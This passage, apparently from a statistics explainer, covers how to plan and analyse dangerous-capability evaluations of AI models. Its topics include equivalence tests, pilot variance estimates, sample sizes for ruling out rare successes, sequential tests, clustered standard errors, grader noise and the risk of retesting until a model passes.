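Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method. They tested this on a public collection of 1,000 small image networks that differ only in their random seed, so the true difference between any two groups is zero. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated the required number of runs, drew that many fresh runs and did the equivalence test. They repeated this whole procedure 5,000 times for each of two margins. The table shows how often the groups passed the equivalence test and the average total number of runs,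 including the pilot.

| Plan | Certified, margin 0.0173 | Average total runs | Certified, margin 0.01 | Average total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot estimate as it stands | 66% | 34 | 60% | 77 |
| 80% upper limit | 80% | 50 | 78% | 121 |
| Standard deviation known in advance | 79% | 24 | 80% | 66 |

The pilot estimate led to too few runs about two thirds of the time. This is partly because variance estimates have a lopsided distribution, which would have reduced the rates to about 70% even if the scores were normally distributed. The rest comes from a minority of seeds that produce much worse networks. In 60% of cases, ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds, and the evaluators then underestimate how much results vary.

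Using the upper limit on the variance restored most of the lost power but required about 50% more runs. The limit exceeded the true variance in only 61% of the pilots, compared with the 80% expected in theory for normally distributed scores. Knopov and Shvai present the result as a check on one collection of networks rather than a general guarantee.

Rare outcomes may matter even more for a dangerous capability, because the unusual runs may be the ones where the model succeeds. Knopov and Shvai warn that if a small share of runs differs drastically from the rest, five runs will often include none of them, and the test may then find equivalence far more than 5% of the time when the true difference is as large as the margin. No formula for the average score will prevent these false findings of equivalence, so evaluators should look at the individual scores.

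Their other data show the risk of borrowing a standard deviation from a different task. Across 25 independently trained copies of the language model BERT, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.002 on one task and 0.061 on another. For a margin of one percentage point, the first task would need only the minimum of five runs per method, but the second would need 636.

### Dividing a fixed budget among several evaluations

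An evaluator may have a fixed number of runs to divide among tests of biology, cybersecurity and other skills. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (Yang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) studies this problem for companies that test many website changes at once. The goal is to minimize the largest type II error among the experiments. If the standard deviations are known, each experiment should get a share of the budget proportional to (σ/Δ)², where σ is its standard deviation and Δ is the smallest effect that matters in it. All the experiments then have the same type II error.

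Suppose an evaluator has 140 runs per model for two task suites, both with a margin of 10 points. The standard deviation is 15 on the biology suite and 30 on the cybersecurity suite. Splitting the runs in proportion to the variance gives 28 to biology and 112 to cybersecurity, and both tests then have 80% power. An equal split of 70 each would give 99% power for biology but 63% for cybersecurity, so an evaluator using t-tests would miss a dangerous gain of 10 points in cybersecurity 37% of the time. With equivalence tests, splitting by variance makes the risk of a false alarm the same for both suites, and the risk of false clearance is 5% under any split.

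Allocating runs by variance alone ignores the margins. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues with 50 experiments and 80,000 users, allocating by variance alone gave a worst-case type II error of nearly 75%, compared with about 10% under their rule.

When the standard deviations are estimated from pilots, some experiments will get too few runs because their pilots underestimated the standard deviation. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor does not help, because the budget is fixed and its division depends only on the ratios between the estimates. Yang and colleagues choose a separate correction for each experiment. They show that, if the pilots are equally large, the easier experiments should usually get the larger corrections. An easy experiment already has a small share of the runs, so an underestimate can leave it with too few, and giving it more takes little from the harder ones.

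The goal in the simulations was to keep the worst type II error within 20 percentage points of the best achievable. Uncorrected pilot estimates met this goal 37.0% of the time, and corrected ones 97.8%. When the average error was minimised instead, the corrections reduced the average excess from about 23 percentage points to 9. The corrections divide the available runs among the tests more sensibly, but if the total budget is too small, every test will still have low power.

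### The 28-run example replanned

If the evaluators knew that the standard deviation was 30, the formula would give 111.3 runs per model, which rounds up to 112. With 112 runs, the standard error and both cutoffs return to their values in the original plan. Tang's correction for estimating σ from the data adds about 0.7 runs per model, so the plan stays at 112.

Suppose the evaluators do not know the standard deviation, so they first run each model 10 times and get a pooled estimate of 30 from this pilot. The table compares their options. The error rates assume that the true standard deviation is 30. For plans that depend on a pilot, they are averages over all possible pilot results.

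| Method | Runs per model | False clearance at a gain of 10, t-test | False clearance at a gain of 10, equivalence test | False alarm at a gain of zero, equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 28 | 65% | 5% | 65% |
| Pilot estimate as it stands | 10 + 112 | 23% | 5% | 23% |
| 80% upper limit | 10 + 156 | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| Stein's procedure | 122 | at most 20% | 5% | at most 20% |
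| Re-estimation midway, ordinary final test | 112 | about 23% | can exceed 5% | about 23% |

Stein's procedure is the most efficient choice if scores are roughly normal, and it suits uplift trials, where each extra participant costs money. For automated tasks, a separate pilot followed by fresh runs seems the better default. This takes more runs, but the final test uses the standard deviation of the main runs, so the result is less affected if the pilot missed unusual scores.

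### A procedure for evaluators

1. Before any runs, write down the margin, α, the target power, the largest affordable number of runs, and the choice of a one-sided equivalence test.
2. Run each model at least 10 times with the same tasks, prompts and tools as in the main evaluation. Have a program report the standard deviation within each model's scores, without the means.
3. Have someone who will not choose the number of runs look through the individual scores for rare successes. If there are any, plan a separate test of how often they occur.
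4. Multiply the pooled standard deviation by the factor for the 80% upper limit, which is 1.18 for 10 runs of each model, and put the result into the sample-size formula. In the example, 30 becomes 35.5 and the formula gives 156 runs per model. If a harmless model may well have a small gain, replace Δ in the formula with the margin minus that gain.
5. If this exceeds the budget, make the scores less noisy or accept more false alarms. With 100 runs per model and a true standard deviation of 30, a model with no gain would still pass 76% of the time. Do not widen the margin or switch to a t-test.
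6. Do all the planned runs, without stopping early or adding more because of the measured gain, and leave the pilot runs out of the final test.
7. Clear the model only if the upper 95% confidence bound for its gain is below the margin. With 156 runs per model and a standard deviation of 30, the measured gain has to be below 4.4 points.
8. Publish the planned and observed standard deviations with the confidence bound. If the model did not pass and the observed value is much higher than planned, use it to plan the next evaluation.

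## Does the problem remain when scores are bounded or each run is a pass or a fail?

On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation cannot exceed 50, so evaluators can plan for the worst case without a pilot. Evaluators need a pilot when scores are unbounded, because the standard deviation could then be almost anything.

To see why, let m be a model's average score. A score x between 0 and 100 satisfies x² ≤ 100x, so the average of the squared scores is at most 100m. The variance is that average minus m², so it is at most m(100 − m). This bound is largest when m is 50, where it equals 2,500, the square of 50. The variance reaches m(100 − m) only if every run scores 0 or 100.

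With 28 runs per model and a standard deviation of 50, the standard error is 13.4 points, and the t-test clears a model with a 10-point gain just under 82% of the time. This is the highest false-clearance rate possible under the original plan. Reducing it to 20% at the same standard deviation requires 310 runs per model, since the sample-size formula gives 2 × 6.18 × 2,500/100 = 309.1.

Dantzig's theorem does not rule out such a plan, because it applies only when the standard deviation has no upper limit. But 310 runs is 11 times the original number, and if the standard deviation is really 15, most of them are unnecessary. They also make the t-test so sensitive that it flags a harmless gain of 4 points 95% of the time. An equivalence test makes better use of the extra runs, because at a standard deviation of 15 it would clear a model with a gain of 7 points 80% of the time.

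The limit is lower if the models have low scores. When both average 10 points, the standard deviation is at most √(10 × 90) = 30, and 112 runs per model are enough for an equivalence test to clear a harmless model 80% of the time.

### Comparing two models on pass/fail tasks

Many dangerous-capability tasks have only two outcomes, such as whether or not the model breaks into a server. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p), as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, so evaluators don't have to guess the standard deviation separately. If they know roughly how often the reference model succeeds, they also know roughly how much the results of a new model with the same success rate would vary. This assumes that runs are independent. If runs are correlated, the variance of the observed success rate is unknown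 again.

The table shows how many runs per model each test needs for 80% power with a margin of 10 percentage points. The two tests no longer need the same number, because a model with a 10-point gain has a different variance from one with no gain.

| Reference model's success rate | Equivalence test, true gain of zero | t-test, true gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 310 | 303 |
| 20% | 198 | 229 |
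| 10% | 112 | 155 |
| 5% | 59 | 109 |

Pass/fail scores have the highest variance possible for a given average, so graded scores usually need fewer runs. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. The software cut the number of planned trials by an average of 95% with continuous scores and 73% with pass/fail scores. However, averaging graded scores can hide a rare complete success, which may be what matters for a dangerous capability.

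Evaluators can also reduce the noise by giving both models the same tasks. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably AI agents work with networks, replays the same faults under different conditions and compares only the pairs of runs where one caused damage and the other did not.

The bottom row of the table is doubtful because the formula relies on the normal approximation, which fails when successes are rare. For a reference model that never succeeds, the formula gives a required sample size of zero for an equivalence test.

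### How the normal approximation fails near zero

Suppose the reference model never succeeds, the new model succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluators run each 28 times. If the new model fails every time, its estimated variance, the standard error and the upper confidence bound are all zero, as if 28 runs had ruled out any gain. If it succeeds once, the measured gain is 3.6 points, the standard error is 3.5 and the upper bound is 9.3, still below the margin. The evaluators therefore clear the new model if it succeeds once or not at all. That happens 22% of the time, so the false-clearance rate is 22% instead of 5%.

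The proof that an equivalence test keeps its error rate assumes normal scores, for which the measured gain and the estimated standard deviation are independent. When successes are rare, the two are correlated. A sample that happens to contain too few successes makes the gain look small and its estimate look precise.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the approximation also fails in less extreme cases. They simulated evaluations of models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often.

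### Ruling out a success rate

For a capability that the reference model lacks entirely, evaluators may not need a comparison. They can test whether the new model's success rate is below a threshold, $p_0$. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats a claim of absence as a one-sided test of this kind. The null hypothesis is that the success rate is $p_0$ or higher, so evaluators again have to reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. They can calculate the error rate exactly, without the normal approximation.

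Take the simplest rule, which clears the model only if it fails every run. A model with success rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Among dangerous models, this is highest for one exactly at the threshold, so false clearance stays at or below α if

$$(1-p_0)^n \le \alpha, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln (1-p_0)}$$

For α = 5%, ruling out a success rate of 5% takes 59 runs with no successes, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the last figure for the false alerts of a program that detects AI-written text.

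This calculation doesn't require a guess about the variance. If evaluators do too few runs, they have to make a weaker claim, but they don't hide a risk. Solving for the success rate gives the upper 95% confidence bound after n clean runs, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 10.1% after 28 runs. Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* notes that the exact formula also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 459 clean runs.

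Ten clean runs rule out very little. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper with ten trials per task, gives a 95% interval from 0 to 28% for a method that never succeeds. Even a 1% success rate can matter if failures are cheap and go unnoticed, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. (How low the threshold should be is a separate question.)

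### What a single success costs

The zero-success rule can fail to clear a harmless model. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs. The evaluators then cannot clear it, because even one success raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, above the 1% threshold.

Evaluators can plan to tolerate a success, but they then need more runs. To rule out 1% they have to choose n so that a model at the threshold would have no more than one success at most 5% of the time:

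$$(1-p_0)^n + n\,p_0\,(1-p_0)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The smallest such n is 473.

| Successes allowed | Runs needed to rule out 1% | Chance of clearance at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of clearance at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The false-clearance rate is at most 5% in every row, and planning more runs reduces only the false alarms. A model with half the threshold rate would need nearly 2,000 runs to have an 80% chance of clearance.

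The evaluators have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan 299 runs, see one success and extend the evaluation to 473 runs, clearing the model if they see no more successes. A model with a 1% success rate then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of clearance is 7.6%. Evaluators who want to use the results to choose when to stop need a test designed for that.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

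Evaluators who calculate an ordinary p-value after every run and stop as soon as it is significant will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with certainty, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, avoids this by comparing two specific success rates. One is the threshold, $p_0$, and the other is a harmless rate, $p_1$. After n runs with k successes, the evaluators calculate how much more probable the results are under the harmless rate:

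$$L = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

The evaluators clear the model once L reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. If the true rate is $p_0$, the expected value of L is 1 after any number of runs. Because L is also never negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluators can therefore check L after every run and still keep the chance of false clearance at or below 5%. At rates above $p_0$, L tends to fall, so that chance is even lower.

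With a threshold of 1% and a harmless rate of 0.1%, each failed run raises L by about 0.9% and each success divides it by ten. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 332 runs, slightly later than under the zero-success rule. One success delays clearance to 587 runs but does not end the evaluation. A model with a true rate of 0.1% is cleared at 332 runs 72% of the time and needs about 445 runs on average.

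Wald's full test also has a lower limit for L at which evaluators stop trying to clear the model. Without it, they could use up their whole budget on a dangerous model that will never pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential test gives the same guarantees as a test with a fixed number of trials, but needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to auditors who choose each new test case based on earlier results. Such a sample cannot measure a model's average performance because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore test the auditor's claim that their strategy will eventually find a group of cases on which the model does badly. Rejecting the claim means that the model has passed this particular audit. It shows that the model is sound in general only if the auditor's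 strategy would have found a weakness if there were one.

Pilditch's software instead stops when the interval around the estimated success rate is narrow. When successes are rare, the interval can become narrow before one occurs. The software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five whenever the estimated rate is below 1%, which delays stopping. In a simulation where about 0.65% of trials were successes, the evaluation stopped after 120 trials without this safeguard and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. The early estimate happened to be too high, but a model with a 0.65% success rate has a 46% chance of failing all 120 trials.

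A narrow interval does not limit the risk of false clearance. In another of Pilditch's simulations, where task difficulty varied moderately, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The software suits evaluators who want to measure many abilities cheaply. A sequential test against a fixed threshold is safer for deciding whether to clear a model.

### Which interval to use

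Statisticians have several replacements for the normal approximation. Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula breaks down when there are no successes, but exact bounds are not difficult to compute. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval extends the zero-success calculation to any number of successes. Its upper 95% bound is the success rate at which the observed number of successes or fewer would occur 5% of the time. The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so its width does not shrink to zero when there are no successes.

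A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the runs. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After k successes in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the evaluators read the upper bound from it.

The choice of method affects how many clean runs are needed before the one-sided 95% bound falls below 1%, and how often a model with a true rate of 1% would pass. The table shows both for each method.

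| Method | Clean runs needed | False clearance at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1 | 99% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 191 | 15% |
| Wilson | 268 | 6.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 298 | 5.0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 299 | 5.0% |

The Jeffreys prior, a common default, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. A Bayesian who believed that rates near zero were more likely would be right to plan fewer runs. But the conclusion would then depend partly on that belief, which a developer and a regulator may not share.

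Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. They judged the methods by average performance over success rates from 0 to 100%, which is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark. But an evaluator clearing a model needs protection at the threshold rate specifically, and only the exact interval guarantees it there. With no successes, the exact interval requires only one more run than the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

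To compare two models with few successes, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many pairs of success rates from the two Beta distributions and taking an interval for the difference. Inverting Fisher's exact test is an alternative that guarantees the error rate at any sample size, but it tends to give intervals that are too wide. It also measures the difference as an odds ratio, and a 10-point margin does not correspond to a single odds ratio. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while going from 1% to 11% multiplies them by about 12.

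### Detecting a difference and certifying a rate

The eight safety suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* have too little power to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The weakest, XSTest, has 250 prompts and 14.9% power, and AdvBench has 520 prompts and 22.6%. (XSTest actually measures whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench, the best of the eight, consists of multiple-choice questions, but developers cite all of them in support of similar claims about safety.)

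The comparison needs many prompts because the difference is only half a percentage point and both models contribute noise. The variances are 0.0099 and 0.004975, so the formula gives 6.18 × 0.014875/0.005², which is the paper's figure of 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% in a single model takes only 299 prompts with no harmful responses, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%.

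The suites are also too small for this purpose at lower rates of harmful responses. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. At a rate of one in ten thousand, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful responses even with 10,000 prompts.

*ANI-Gamut* avoids the confusion by fitting its sample size to its claim. It aims to show that agents under one set of conditions cause damage less than 1% of the time, so it plans a few hundred runs for each combination it tests, about what the rule of three requires. Other evaluators have been less careful. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

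An adaptive attack campaign can be a better remedy than more prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a campaign in which skilled testers keep adapting their attack. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, which are illustrative rates, one failed campaign would be about as informative as 4,400 clean prompts are for telling whether a harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Two independent campaigns against a dangerous model would both fail only 1% of the time.

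Each campaign counts as one run, however many prompts it contains, because the testers base each prompt on the last. The evaluators also have to know the 90% success rate, which they can estimate only by trying the method on a model known to have the capability. According to the paper, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

### Testing several capabilities

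An evaluation usually covers more than one capability, and each test carries a risk of false clearance. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities and the tests are independent, the evaluators will wrongly clear at least one of them 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections for this, Bonferroni and the less strict Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so with ten capabilities each test uses an α of 0.5%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 528 clean runs instead of 299.

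Whether evaluators need a correction depends on how the developer will use the results. If it will decide separately for each capability whether to remove the safeguards, every false clearance does harm and a correction makes sense. If it will release the model only after all ten tests have cleared it, 299 runs per test keep the risk of a wrong release at 5% without a correction, for the same reason that TOST can use the full α in each of its two tests.

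## What can break the bound in a real evaluation?

Planning on the wrong standard deviation can cause more false alarms, but an equivalence test still keeps false clearance at 5% because the evaluators calculate the standard error afresh from the scores. False clearance can exceed 5% if that calculation is wrong. For example, if they calculate a standard error of 4.0 points when the true standard error is 8.0, no later step corrects the mistake.

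For a model whose true gain is exactly at the margin,

$$P(\text{false clearance}) = \Phi\left(-z_{1-\alpha}\times\frac{SE_{\text{calculated}}}{SE_{\text{true}}}\right)$$

The rate is 5% when the two standard errors agree, 21% when the calculated one is half the true one, and 29% when it is a third. (Evaluators can also break the bound by letting the total variance decide the number of runs, or by setting the margin as a multiple of the observed standard deviation.)

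### Repeated runs on the same tasks

Counting repeated runs on the same task as independent can make the standard error too small. In the example so far, a run was an attempt at the whole suite. Suppose instead that the evaluators draw seven tasks for each model from a large collection and run each task four times. They again have 28 scores per model with a standard deviation of 15. But the four scores on a hard task will tend to be low, so the 28 scores give a less precise estimate of the model's average over the collection than scores on 28 different tasks would.

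The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from chance differences between runs on the same task. If ρ is 0.5, each part is half of 225, or 112.5. Averaging over seven tasks divides the first part by 7, and averaging over 28 runs divides the second by 28, so the variance of a model's mean is 112.5/7 + 112.5/28 = 20.1. Evaluators who treat the runs as independent calculate 225/28 = 8.0. The true variance is 2.5 times as large. With m runs per task, the factor is

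$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

which survey statisticians call the design effect.

The true standard error of the gain is therefore 6.3 points instead of 4.0. The evaluators still clear the model if its measured gain is below 3.4 points, which now happens 15% of the time for a model with a true gain of 10 points. The table shows the same calculation for other values. The number of tasks does not affect the result.

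| Runs per task | False clearance, ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| 16 | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| 64 | 36% | 39% | 41% |

Repeating the same tasks more often makes the problem worse. The calculated standard error keeps shrinking, but the true one cannot fall below the limit set by the number of tasks, so the false-clearance rate approaches 50%.

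Measured correlations are often this high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. The median correlation was 0.74, and about 80% of the time a model got the same pass-or-fail result on all five runs of a problem. AI agents vary more between runs. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest was for an agent that solved only 6.6% of the hardest questions.

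Even researchers who know about the problem can make this mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues explain the two sources of variance correctly, but elsewhere in the paper they recommend a standard error that divides by the total number of runs. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether agents that refuse harmful requests in words also avoid harmful actions, pools three runs per configuration and acknowledges that this makes its standard errors too small. As a check, it repeats the analysis with one randomly chosen run per configuration, and 13 of the 16 significant differences remain significant.

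Whether the pooled standard error is too small depends on what the evaluators want to claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the American standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If the evaluators are only describing a model's performance on their seven tasks, differences between tasks are not noise and the pooled standard error is too large. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, ran one agent three times on 26 tasks. Resampling the runs while keeping the tasks fixed gave an interval of only 0.305 to 0.326, but that interval does not account for how performance might differ on new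 tasks. A safety claim usually has to cover the wider universe, because an attacker is not limited to the evaluators' tasks.

### When both models attempt the same tasks

The calculation above assumes that the evaluators draw each model's tasks separately. If both models attempt the same seven tasks, some of the noise cancels, because a hard task lowers both scores. Let r be the correlation, across tasks, between the two models' underlying average scores. The true variance of the measured gain is then

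$$m\rho(1-r) + (1-\rho)$$

times the value for independent runs. With four runs per task and ρ = 0.5, false clearance is 15% if r is 0, 9% if r is 0.5, and 5% if r is 0.75. If r is 1, it is only 1%, and the evaluators are holding back harmless models unnecessarily.

According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), question scores on popular benchmarks correlate at between 0.3 and 0.7 across leading models. If chance differences between runs lowered these measured correlations, the underlying r should be higher. But r could be low for a dangerous capability, where a new model may improve greatly on two tasks and not at all on the others.

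Evaluators can avoid guessing r by subtracting the reference model's average from the new model's average on each task and treating the seven differences as the data. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √7, and the critical value of t with 6 degrees of freedom is 1.943. The differences reflect both correlations, so the false-clearance rate is 5% for any r and ρ if the differences are roughly normal.

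### Analysing tasks instead of runs

If the models had separate tasks, the evaluators can average the four runs on each task and compare one model's seven averages with the other's. This also restores the 5% limit, but a model with no gain now fails the test more than half the time, because the 28 runs provided less information than the plan assumed.

To get back to 80% power, the evaluators need more tasks. With ρ = 0.5, they need about 28 tasks per model if they run each task once, 18 if they run each four times, and at least 14 no matter how many times they run each. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

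Good tasks can be expensive, though, especially if a biologist or a security expert has to write them. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs per task,

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\times\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

where σ_w² is the variance between runs on a task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks, and the c's are the costs of a new task and of one run. If ρ is 0.5 and a task costs as much as 100 runs, ten runs per task is best. They also recommend at least two or three runs per task in a pilot, because a single run cannot show how much of the variance comes from each source.

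When some tasks have more runs than others, evaluators can keep the individual scores and calculate a clustered standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this method from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. For every pair of scores in the same group, the formula multiplies their deviations from the overall mean and adds the product to the variance. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, while the usual formula gave 0.44. Understating the standard error by that much in an equivalence test would raise the rate of false clearance to about 30%.

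Clustered standard errors need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both the usual and the clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely when samples were small. With seven tasks per model, the clustered formula and the normal cutoff of 1.645 would give a false-clearance rate of about 8%. Using Student's t on task averages is safer here because t allows for the small number of tasks.

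Tasks can come in groups, for example if the same expert wrote several of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that a benchmark may draw on only 2 to 10 sources. If each category of task comes from a single source, no analysis of the scores can show how much the sources differ.

### Hierarchical models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that models all the levels together: runs within tasks, tasks within domains, and domains within an evaluation. The estimate for a task with few runs also uses data from similar tasks, which statisticians call partial pooling. A shorter account from UK AISI, also titled *HiBayES*, reports that the method could handle GAIA tasks that agents either always or never solved. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*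 compares the method with three simpler ones. On an agent benchmark, the method's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full guidance behind the NIST summary, uses a related type of model to separate the sources of variance and estimate each question's difficulty. NIST notes that the extra precision depends on extra assumptions. Seven tasks provide little information about how much tasks vary, so a Bayesian version depends heavily on the prior for that variance, and its 95% interval does not guarantee a 5% false-clearance rate. Partial pooling also pulls an unusually high task score towards the average, even though that task may be the one that matters.

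When evaluators use such a model to clear an AI system, it is better to calculate the interval for the gain and check that its upper end is below the margin. Luettgau and colleagues list full overlap between two intervals as support for equivalence, but noisy data produce wide intervals, which overlap easily, so this rule would have the same fault as the t-test.

### Prompts and graders

Evaluators may use a single prompt and a single AI model to grade every answer. The choice of prompt or grader can shift all the scores together, which the spread between runs does not reveal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that intervals that ignore these choices become less reliable as the number of test items grows, for the same reason as in the table above.

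Messing had three AI graders judge 141 answers for safety, using five versions of the grading prompt and eight repetitions at each of three levels of randomness. Disagreement between graders about particular answers made up 44% of the variance, while the wording of the prompt mattered little. The usual standard error was 43% too small. If a clearance test had the same error, its false-clearance rate would be 17%. Using three graders and three prompts halved the standard error at nine times the cost. The full design, with all the repetitions, reduced it by only another 3% at 120 times the cost.

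A grader who is equally strict with two models does little harm to a comparison between them. But if the grader fails to recognize that a new model's unfamiliar methods would work, the measured gain will be too small, and evaluators cannot discover the error without a second grader.

### Unequal noise and rare successes

The proof of the 5% limit assumes that both models' scores have the same standard deviation. A moderate difference does little harm if the evaluators run both models equally often. But suppose they have 280 old runs of the reference model, with a standard deviation of 15, and 28 runs of the new model, with a standard deviation of 30. The pooled estimate comes mostly from the less variable reference model, so it gives a standard error of 3.3 points when the true one is 5.7, and false clearance rises to 17%. Welch's t-test avoids this problem by estimating each model's variance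 separately.

The proof also assumed normal scores. Averages of many runs are usually close to normal even if the individual scores are not, so mild skew matters little. Rare, extreme successes are a bigger problem. Suppose the scale has no upper limit, and a new model performs like the reference except that it scores 1,000 points more in one run in a hundred. Its true average gain is 10 points, but 28 runs will include no such success 75% of the time, and the model will then look no better than the reference. If its other scores have a standard deviation of 15, the equivalence test clears the model about 60% of the time.

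A different test would not solve this. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that if evaluators assume only that the distribution of scores has an average, a test that limits false clearance to 5% for every such distribution can clear harmless models at most 5% of the time. As with Dantzig's theorem, only a useless test meets the requirement. Suppose a second model matches a harmless one except for a tiny chance of a score large enough to raise its average gain to 10 points. For any fixed number of runs, that chance can be so small that the two models will almost certainly produce the same kind of data. The test must therefore clear them almost equally often, and it can clear the second at most 5% of the time.

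Scores on a scale from 0 to 100 can't be extremely large, so evaluators can get a guarantee without assuming normality. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of bounded scores falls far from its expected value, whatever their distribution. Evaluators who use it to set the cutoff need about 365 runs per model for 80% power when the standard deviation is 15, compared with 28 under the normal assumption. That many runs may be affordable for a cheap automated task, but not for a trial with human participants.

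Looking for rare successes directly is usually more practical. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyses separately whether an agent's run succeeded at all and how high it scored if it did. Evaluators can likewise use an equivalence test for the average score and an exact test for the rate of complete successes, though ruling out a low rate takes far more than 28 runs.

### Trying again until the model passes

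A dangerous model has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent evaluations, and a higher chance if the developer can choose among many versions. Messing cites a finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published only the best result. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest score. With 27 independent attempts, a model with a 10-point gain would have a 75% chance of passing at least once. The chance is lower if every attempt uses the same tasks, because luck in the choice of tasks then affects all the attempts, but it is still above the 5% for a single attempt.

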